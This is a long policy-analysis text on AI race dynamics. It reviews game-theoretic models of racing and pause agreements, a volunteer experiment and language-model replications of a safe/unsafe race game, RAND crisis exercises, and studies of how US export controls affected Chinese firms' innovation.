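### Would a worse disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the severity of the danger is not enough to restrain both sides in a race for AGI, because a country that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival causes it. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a severe enough danger is thought to restrain both sides.

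Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and whoever deploys has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. A country that deploys first expects 50 − 500 = −450. A country that waits while its rival deploys expects −500. Deploying is terrible, but still 50 better than waiting. If each side would lose 10,000 instead, the figures are −4,950 and −5,000, so the difference is still 50 and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

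Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe becomes more severe. Sharing the prize would shrink it. In the example above, if the winner had to give up half the prize, deploying and waiting would both be worth −475, so there would be no reason to rush. Tan also proposes making developers liable for harm, though nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster.

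Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the models make different assumptions about what each side expects the other to do. Tan starts with a race already under way in which the rival deploys regardless. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm watch the other and slow down in response, so a firm that pauses may make the world safer, and a larger hazard gives both more reason to pause. Tan contrasts the race already under way with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of players who have not yet started to race, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Because communication between rivals can change what each side expects, it is more valuable than the models' calculations about catastrophe might suggest.

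### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes.

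Development becomes safer over time in this model because safety knowledge accumulates. One year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down also means spending longer with dangerous systems, but in Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it.

In Gan's model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. The labs race partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because each wants the prize. The prize matters more in the main scenario. Removing the contest for it before removing the other cause closes over 90% of the gap in risk, although its contribution is 65%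 when averaged over both orders of removal.

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to use half their compute for capability research, which yields the 18 months. The model is therefore not evidence that a real race would take that long. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the contest's average contribution falls to 44%. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the labs do not choose to use half their compute this way, however strong the contest is.

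The 69 months are a result of the model, and they require a drastic rule. With Gan's values, a lab that spends a share x of its compute on capability research finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22, because compute doubles every six months and research has diminishing returns. Under the formula, a 69-month takeoff requires labs to spend only about 0.06% of their compute on capability research. That is less than 1/800 of the share that racing labs spend, and there is little reason to trust a simple square-root rule across such a range. The comparison is better evidence that modest limits would achieve little than that an optimal policy would take 69 months.

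Gan concludes that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because the lab's rivals slow down only partly in response. Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race because it sets no speed limit.

In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance the shared frontier, so each would bear the full danger it added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release. The model also leaves out criminals and terrorists who might misuse published findings.

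### Should rivals know more about each other?

In all these models where the number of competitors can vary, adding competitors tends to make a race more dangerous. The models differ on how information affects the danger.

| Model | What rivals can see | Effect on safety | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capability | Usually harmful when enmity is high | The smallest lead wins |
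| Emery and colleagues | Each other's capability | Harmful if small leads are decisive, often helpful otherwise | Luck also affects who wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Each other's latest internal capability | Helpful | Firms can respond to what they see |
| Gan | All capability findings | Helpful | Nobody can get ahead |

A team has more reason to cut safety when it learns it is level with its rival than when it learns it is far ahead. In Armstrong's model, the teams choose their safety only once, so neither can promise to slow down if the other does. In Emery and colleagues' model, luck also affects the outcome, so a tiny advantage matters less and teams that are far apart cut safety less. The problem changes again when firms can respond to each other, because each can make its restraint depend on what the other is doing.

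This suggests that governments should be careful about what they disclose. A table ranking national AI programmes might encourage two close competitors to hurry, while inspections that let each see whether the other had broken an agreement would help both hold back. Publishing technical findings not only shows the follower that it is behind but also gives it the means to catch up.

### From companies to countries

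No authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, so any limit on their pace must be one both want to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends the takeoff model to two countries and asks how long such an agreement could last.

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. This supports Amodei's argument, since a lead may provide more time than its length suggests. But Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can lower the leader's own risk of catastrophe while raising the world's, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when a racing follower can catch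 up at a dangerous stage.

Suppose both countries pause capability research and continue safety research. Either could cheat by developing a stronger model in secret. The other needs time to find out and restart its own programme before the cheater benefits. Gan calls this time the response window.

The time a country would need to reach the frozen frontier by cheating shrinks even while everyone complies, because data centres keep growing during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. As this window shortens, monitoring has to become quicker and more expensive. After 18.9 months, the window falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

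The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also carry out matching safety research that each can verify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test, includes a five-year pause. Because growth in compute shortens the agreement, a limit on new data centres would presumably help it last longer, which makes chips relevant to safety agreements as well as to the rivalry.

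Here, what helps a safety agreement last goes against the weaker country's interests. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American export controls might therefore help a pause last, but they would also make it less attractive to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise makes American restraint conditional on Chinese restraint.

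Gan assumes each country's gains from cooperation rather than deriving them from its politics. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, although inspectors might also learn military or commercial secrets. Gan also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, and the agreement would fail sooner if that window shrank too. The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast. The useful finding is that a pause can become harder to keep while both sides are honouring it, so negotiators would need to strengthen inspections over time or limit the growth of compute.

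### Is there a race at all?

All the models above assume that getting ahead brings some gain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent assumed the same when he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that the gain resembles a prize.

They make three main points about the competition. First, the race for military AI has no end point, so the United States could not win it in any lasting sense without conquering or disabling China. Second, knowledge leaks, so a developer that moves faster also speeds up its competitors. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 proved that giving models time to reason before answering worked at scale, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Third, customers switch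 between AI models easily, which makes it hard for a first mover to keep a market.

The absence of a finish line does not remove the incentive to race. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has no finish line. Each firm earns more when it is more capable and less when its rival is more capable, and racing is still an equilibrium when the hazard is low. Arbel and Tokson's point is a stronger objection to Tan's model, in which the loser gets almost nothing.

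A better objection is that advances leak. If a rival can copy an advance within months, being first is worth less, and Gan's model of the three labs implies that they should slow down. But Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. For decades, only a few producers have made the most advanced lithography machines and stealth aircraft, because these depend on industrial capacity and knowledge that is hard to write down. Much of the competition between states is over chips and the machines that make them, so a lead there could outlast any lead in AI models.

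The most serious challenge to their view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and a small lead grows by itself. Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a lasting advantage. By September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. His report makes their expectation of a slowdown less secure, but it does not show that a lead would last, because China's systems could start improving themselves a few months later. The leader would stay far ahead only if its advantage grew faster than its rivals could copy it or repeat the process.

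A different objection is that China has other goals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They think an American sprint to win such a race could provoke one, which the United States might lose and which might lead to war or to humanity losing control of the AI. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and together with other countries.

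Brookings describes Chinese labs as focused on efficiency and lower deployment costs, but attributes this to a shortage of chips and capital as they try to keep pace with American labs. A company that builds cheap models because it cannot afford large training runs may still want the same prize as its competitors. The labs' emphasis on efficiency is therefore weak evidence about what they or the Chinese government would do with more compute.

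Arbel and Tokson argue that even a mistaken belief in a race can set off the spiral of fear and investment that Clancy and Naugle describe. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and restraint are equilibria, gives this argument a formal basis. In that range, two players who would otherwise have held back can race because each expects the other to. But expecting restraint from a rival that is racing would also be dangerous, and Amodei fears that a China in the lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that anyone making such a claim needs to specify which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since drones also require factories, minerals and energy.

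How Chinese labs use additional chips would help settle whether they are in the same race as American labs. If they use the chips for much larger training runs, scarcity was probably holding them back. If they mostly serve more customers with existing models, that would strengthen the case that they want a different prize. Neither result would end the race among American labs, which Gan's three-lab model and the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can explain without a foreign rival.

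## How people behave and what they say when AI is presented as a race

The players in race models work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do by paying volunteers to play such a race online (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

Each volunteer represented a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which took their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which took it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end, but it would last nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied got 50 points each.

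In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and a winner's chance of a setback was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For example, under a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

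### One race, round by round

Suppose Ana and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60%. Both choose Safe for three rounds and earn 3 points each. In the fourth round, Ben chooses Unsafe while Ana stays Safe, so Ben earns 2.4 points to Ana's 0.6 and leads by half a step. Ana switches to Unsafe in the fifth round, and both keep choosing Unsafe until the race ends after nine rounds.

Ben has gone 12 steps and Ana 11.5. Ana keeps 13.6 points. Ben has 15.4 points from the rounds and 100 for winning, but he chose Unsafe in six of the nine rounds, so he has a 40% chance of losing it all. On average, that leaves him with 69.2 points. If both had stayed Safe throughout, each would have had 59 points for certain.

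Copying Ben did not narrow the gap, because Ana could only have caught up in a round where she chose Unsafe and Ben chose Safe.

The table gives the average points a player would earn from other ways of playing nine rounds.

| The player's choices | The rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
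| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a 10% maximum, there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. With the higher maximums, both players would prefer that both stay Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize at little risk, even when the maximum is 90%, because the smallest lead is enough to win, as in Armstrong's model.

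The rules also don't penalize a loser for unsafe choices. With a 90% maximum, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe would earn 16.6 points by choosing Safe once and losing by half a step, but an average of 6.8 by matching the rival throughout. In Emery and colleagues' model, by contrast, the loser's safety also counts.

### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

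The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level. This may be partly because the reward for a single well-timed Unsafe choice hardly changes between the two levels. The researchers also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe, but it did not.

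When the maximum risk was 10%, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so they may respond to risk once it is low enough. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the first results and recruited it after the others had finished. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, so the difference in behaviour could come from who took part. The difference is not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

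Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient in their fullest model is 0.607, which means a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of the other player choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time.

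Some of this may not be copying. Two people who both like to take risks will each often choose Unsafe after the other does, even if neither is reacting to the other. A second model in the paper allows for this by giving each pair its own underlying rate of Unsafe choices. In that model, the coefficient drops to 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the estimates show associations and do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

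The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the model leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead.

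The paper recommends more transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to safety, but its experiment did not test any of these. Players could not talk to each other or make binding promises, though they had more transparency than any real developer. After every round, each saw the rival's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk, and they still chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Because every player saw this information, the experiment cannot show whether it made them more or less careful. The result does suggest that transparency alone is not enough to make players act with restraint when a tiny lead wins everything.

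All participants also read the same instructions about a race for supremacy, so the experiment measures how people behave in a race but not how much the language contributed to that behaviour. Testing the effect of the word "race" would require a second group playing under identical rules with a neutral description, such as two companies developing products.

### Language models in the same race

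A government could rehearse a crisis by asking a language model to play its rival, which would be cheaper than assembling experts, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for caution. The study compared the first five rounds of the two-player race as played by seven models, each against a copy of itself, with those played by 340 people in the original experiment.

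| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks almost human on this measure, but not much beyond it. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared among people. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fitted two, both of which began with the two sides choosing Safe. A planner who ran Claude Opus 5 a hundred times might mistake its consistent results for a reliable forecast, when a hundred people would have played in different ways.

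The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players was the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stated risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In this respect, it was closer than people were to an evolutionary model of the game, in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. The evolutionary model predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, while people's rates were 64%, 56% and 56%.

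The share of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as players were added. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. In the theoretical models, extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous. These small trials are a poor test of that, because each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

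A few words of instruction had much larger effects. Pham and colleagues told models how willing the executive running their company was to take risks, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relationship with behaviour. The way a simulated Chinese leader is described may therefore determine the outcome of the exercise.

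The story used to present a game can affect how a model plays it. In the closest thing to a framing experiment in either paper, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never chose Unsafe when the instructions described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same rules came with other stories. This is weak evidence about framing because Qwen had trouble following the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of play after a round and 17% of questions about expected payoffs.

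Pham and colleagues gave this full test of understanding only to Qwen. The seven models in the main comparison may have followed the game much better than Qwen, or they may have chosen plausible moves without keeping track of the score. A low rate of Unsafe choices could therefore reflect caution, a sound calculation or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

### Exercises with human teams

In simulation exercises, people can negotiate, keep secrets, spend money and argue with their own side, rather than only choose between two options. The exercises also give their designers more ways to influence the result.

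Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which people play the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their conclusions are impressions, and the game's rules already contained assumptions about how AI would develop.

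The rules and the choice of players can affect how a game goes. In one game with five players, the American side led an effort to cooperate on safety research and stop the development of advanced AI through an international agreement. The person playing China had played before and put large resources into secret moves from the start, which led to a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The game might have gone differently with another rule for secret spending or a newcomer playing China.

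The AI Futures Project's exercises go further by assigning some of the governments' aims. In one version, the American government is unusually competent and worried about AI, and leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In another, the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, and considers both existential risk and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Players can use such games to explore how a government with those aims might try to get a deal and what could go wrong, but not to learn how likely a government is to want one, because the organisers chose that in advance.

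RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which players advise the US government during an AI crisis. Girven, a member of the team, says it ran 52 two-hour sessions in one year, using nine scenarios. Players spent more than 1,400 hours in these sessions in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, who knew far more about the subject than the volunteers in the online experiment.

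Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six sessions of play. Players first learn from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support. The players discuss what this means for national security and recommend what the president should do.

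Players often called for more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while players who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

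Players' beliefs about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage explain much of this split. Those who expected such an advantage recommended more aggressive action and were prepared to bypass the government's normal procedures to carry it out. The belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Arbel and Tokson are sceptical that the race has a prize, but beliefs about it could affect policy well before anyone settles the question.

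The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built what it said it had. They also wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An adviser who mistakes a company's sales pitch for a real breakthrough may recommend emergency measures that aren't needed.

Two Moonshots cannot show how often rivals would cooperate. All the players are on the American side, so none of them can accept an offer from Washington, reject it or cheat. The scenario also begins with China already racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and players might have recommended something quite different if they had been given an intelligence report expressing that doubt.

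RAND's other scenarios suggest how much an exercise's starting point affects the resulting advice. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on an exercise about a biological threat. The measures they draw from it include early-warning systems for disease and monitoring of the spread of dangerous capabilities. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four sessions of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players act as a committee of the National Security Council. People tend to propose remedies for the crisis they are given, so a series with more race scenarios would probably produce more advice about racing.

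The exercises are good evidence of which arguments informed people find persuasive, but poor evidence of how often governments would act on those arguments. They can still serve their purpose, which RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes as preparing decision-makers for disruption.

Experts who discuss AI competition outside a game can question the premise that it is a race. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a discussion in which panellists agreed that the United States could not plan its AI strategy without considering China, but warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetrical "race". They also thought that scores on standard tests were a poor guide to strategic risk, and preferred to ask whether a system could, for example, automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect a military outcome. By that reasoning, two countries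 with similar published scores could still differ widely in the abilities that worry their governments.

### From players to governments

The volunteers in the online race could lose a few pounds, and each setback hurt only the player who had it. A government that neglects safety when developing advanced AI could harm its own citizens and everyone else's. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own bonus, or less careful because others would suffer most of the harm. The experiment could not test which, because it included no disaster that affected all the players.

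Government decisions also involve several people, who may disagree. In Two Moonshots, players who saw the same intelligence recommended opposite policies, so the decision could depend on which advisers a president trusts. A change of national security adviser might then matter more than a change in the rival's behaviour. The online experiment doesn't capture this, because each volunteer answered to nobody.

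The missing Chinese side is a larger problem. Nobody in RAND's exercise played for Beijing, and the largest national groups in the online experiment were South African and Polish. Strangers on Prolific copied one another, which is a reason to look for the same pattern between Washington and Beijing. But the two governments have intelligence services, diplomats and decades of dealings with each other, and either might read the other's move as a bluff, a mistake or a bargaining tactic. The volunteers had little reason to consider those possibilities.

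These studies provide just as little evidence of what the public would accept, because neither paid volunteers nor invited experts are a representative sample of any country's voters. A useful survey would make voters choose between staying ahead in AI and making it safe, since many could sensibly say yes to both if asked about each separately. For instance, it could ask whether they would accept a smaller lead over China in return for an agreement that inspectors could check. It would also include the word "race" in the question for some respondents but not others, and ask a matching question in China.

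## Natural experiments: what trade restrictions did to innovation

Companies hit by a real export restriction have far more at stake than the players in a simulated race. Their accounts and patents show what they did, but it is harder to know what they would have done without the restriction. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, spent 101.5 billion yuan on research and development (R&D) in 2018. In May 2019, the US government added it to the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which companies may supply controlled goods only under licence. By 2022, Huawei was spending 161.5 billion yuan, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. Its R&D spending grew by about 12% a year over those four years, down from about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, so the increase may not have been a response to the restriction.

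Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose importers of a restricted component raise their average R&D spending from 10 million yuan a year to 15 million, while importers of an unrestricted component go from 8 million to 10 million. Spending rose by 5 million in the first group and 2 million in the second, so the estimated effect is 3 million. The estimate is different if we compare percentage growth. The second group grew by 25%, and the same growth would have taken the first group to 12.5 million, which gives an estimated effect of 2.5 million, or 20%.

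Both answers depend on the assumption that the two groups would have grown alike without the restriction. Nobody can observe that, but it is more plausible if they grew alike for years beforehand. The method also measures only the difference between the groups, so if the affected firms hired their extra engineers from the unaffected ones, the estimate would be positive even though the country did no more research than before.

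### The goods that came off the list

In July 2006, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule to stop goods with both civilian and military uses from strengthening China's armed forces. The draft covered 77 product categories. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then dropped 18 categories. The final rule, issued in June 2007, covered the other 59. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would use the goods for military purposes, and many avoided the legal risk by not selling.

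Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied about 10,000 Chinese firms up to 2013, comparing those that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with those that had imported one of the dropped products but no controlled one. Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms increased R&D spending by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3% and active inventors (people named on at least one application that year) by 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1% and other patents by 41.6%, so the firms did more than try to replace those products.

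The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Other countries did not make up the difference, as the firms' imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%. Some of this drop may come from how Liu and colleagues defined the groups. Every affected firm had imported a controlled product at least once before 2007 and no comparison firm had, so ordinary changes in purchasing would have narrowed the gap anyway. The extra innovation did not make up for the lost inputs, at least by 2013, and the affected firms' sales were 3.4% lower than they would otherwise have been.

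The patent results hold when the researchers count only patents that the Chinese office later granted. This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, because Chinese law since 2008 has not allowed patents on technology already known abroad. The R&D result is less secure. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rises in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the rise in R&D spending did not. Another method, which needs complete records and so uses far fewer firms, gave estimates of similar size, but the estimate for total patents was no longer statistically significant.

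The comparison is also open to doubt because officials did not choose the dropped products at random. They kept the products with the most military value, and Beijing may have been directing money to the same fields. If so, some of the apparent effect of the American rule would come from Chinese subsidies.

Chinese companies that made the controlled goods also seem to have responded. Among suppliers to the affected firms, patents related to the controlled products rose by 361%, while other patents did not change significantly. The percentage is so large because these suppliers started with only about 0.02 such patents per firm per year. The increase was about 0.07.

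Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014. A firm that invented a substitute in 2010 and won customers with it would therefore count as an affected supplier, while one that tried and failed might not. This probably exaggerates the effect.

### Firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List restricts named organisations and usually covers nearly all the controlled American technology they might buy. For most Chinese firms on the list, officials refuse licences by default.

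*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listing reduces innovation. It matched Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patenting records. The listed firms went on to file 9.9% fewer patents. The decline was 14.0% after adjusting for citations from later patents, which suggests that the patents also became weaker.

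Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. After they were listed, these firms had fewer American co-inventors per patent. Firms without such partners, if anything, patented more. Cao and colleagues also found smaller losses among firms that already had many good patents and in sectors where China was close to the American level.

Other researchers have found more innovation among listed firms. Hayakawa and Yang describe studies by Anwar and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues that found listed firms had more patents or spent more on R&D relative to their assets. Hu and colleagues found that R&D rose relative to firm size, but patents changed little or not at all.

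A firm's ratio of R&D to assets can rise without any extra research. In a study of Chinese manufacturers and IT firms from 2015 to 2022, Hayakawa and Yang found that listing had no significant effect on R&D spending but reduced total assets. If a firm keeps spending 5 million yuan on R&D while its assets shrink from 100 million to 64 million, the ratio rises from 5% to 7.8%.

A fall in assets of that size is realistic. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studies 149 listed firms using accounts from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that listing reduced total assets by 36%, revenue by 58% and employment by 33%. The estimated revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

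Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank without getting noticeably closer to bankruptcy. But the sample includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which leaves out any that closed quickly. The study may also overstate the damage, because its data do not show whether firms moved business to new, unlisted affiliates.

Government money may partly explain how a firm could lose half its revenue and keep up its research. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing a presumption of refusal received more subsidies after listing. Where officials judged licences case by case, firms built up their inventories instead, probably in case the rules became stricter.

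A preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports that publicly traded firms filed more patents after the US added them to its Entity List, and raised their annual R&D spending by about 195 million to 248 million yuan more than other publicly traded firms did. The firms on the list spent much more on R&D, averaging 684 million yuan a year compared with 199 million for the others. If every firm had raised its spending by 30%, the gap would have widened by about 146 million yuan even if the Entity List had no effect. The statistical weighting may reduce this problem, but an increase measured in yuan is weak evidence when the groups' spending differs so much.

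The draft also finds more R&D and patenting at unlisted firms that imported the same products from the United States. Its abstract reports more patents at the listed firms' direct Chinese suppliers, but its results section reports fewer.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Affected firms | Comparison firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
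| Cao and colleagues | Firms put on the Entity List in 2013–2019 | Unlisted firms with similar patent records | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms on the Entity List, 2015–2022 | Matched unlisted firms | No significant change in R&D spending |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Publicly traded firms on the Entity List | Other publicly traded firms | R&D and patents up |
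| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the Entity List, 2012–2024 | Similar unlisted firms | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33% |

Some of these results are compatible because the restrictions cut off different things. An importer hit by the 2007 rule lost certain components but could still buy other American technology and work with American inventors. A firm on the Entity List could lose all three. The World Bank result fits this explanation well, since only firms with American partners patented less.

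The choice of comparison firms matters more for the Entity List than for the 2007 rule. Officials list firms they consider technologically threatening, which are often already growing fast. Researchers who compare them with ordinary firms may mistake growth that was already under way for an effect of the listing, and Hayakawa and Yang point out that Hu and colleagues did not allow for this. The World Bank researchers and Hayakawa and Yang both used matched comparison firms, and neither team found an overall increase in innovation. The evidence that cutting off a component leads its users to do more research is therefore better than the evidence that listing a firm makes it more innovative.

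The studies also cover different periods. The United States listed only 42 Chinese entities between 1997 and 2010, when the list mainly targeted weapons programmes, and added 411 between 2018 and 2022, mostly high-tech firms. A study that starts in 1997 therefore averages across very different policies. The World Bank study follows the last firms listed for at most about two years, while the study of the 2007 rule follows firms for six years and finds that their response grew over time. Some listed firms may recover later. Albertson and colleagues find a partial recovery in intangible assets, which include patents, in the fourth and fifth years.

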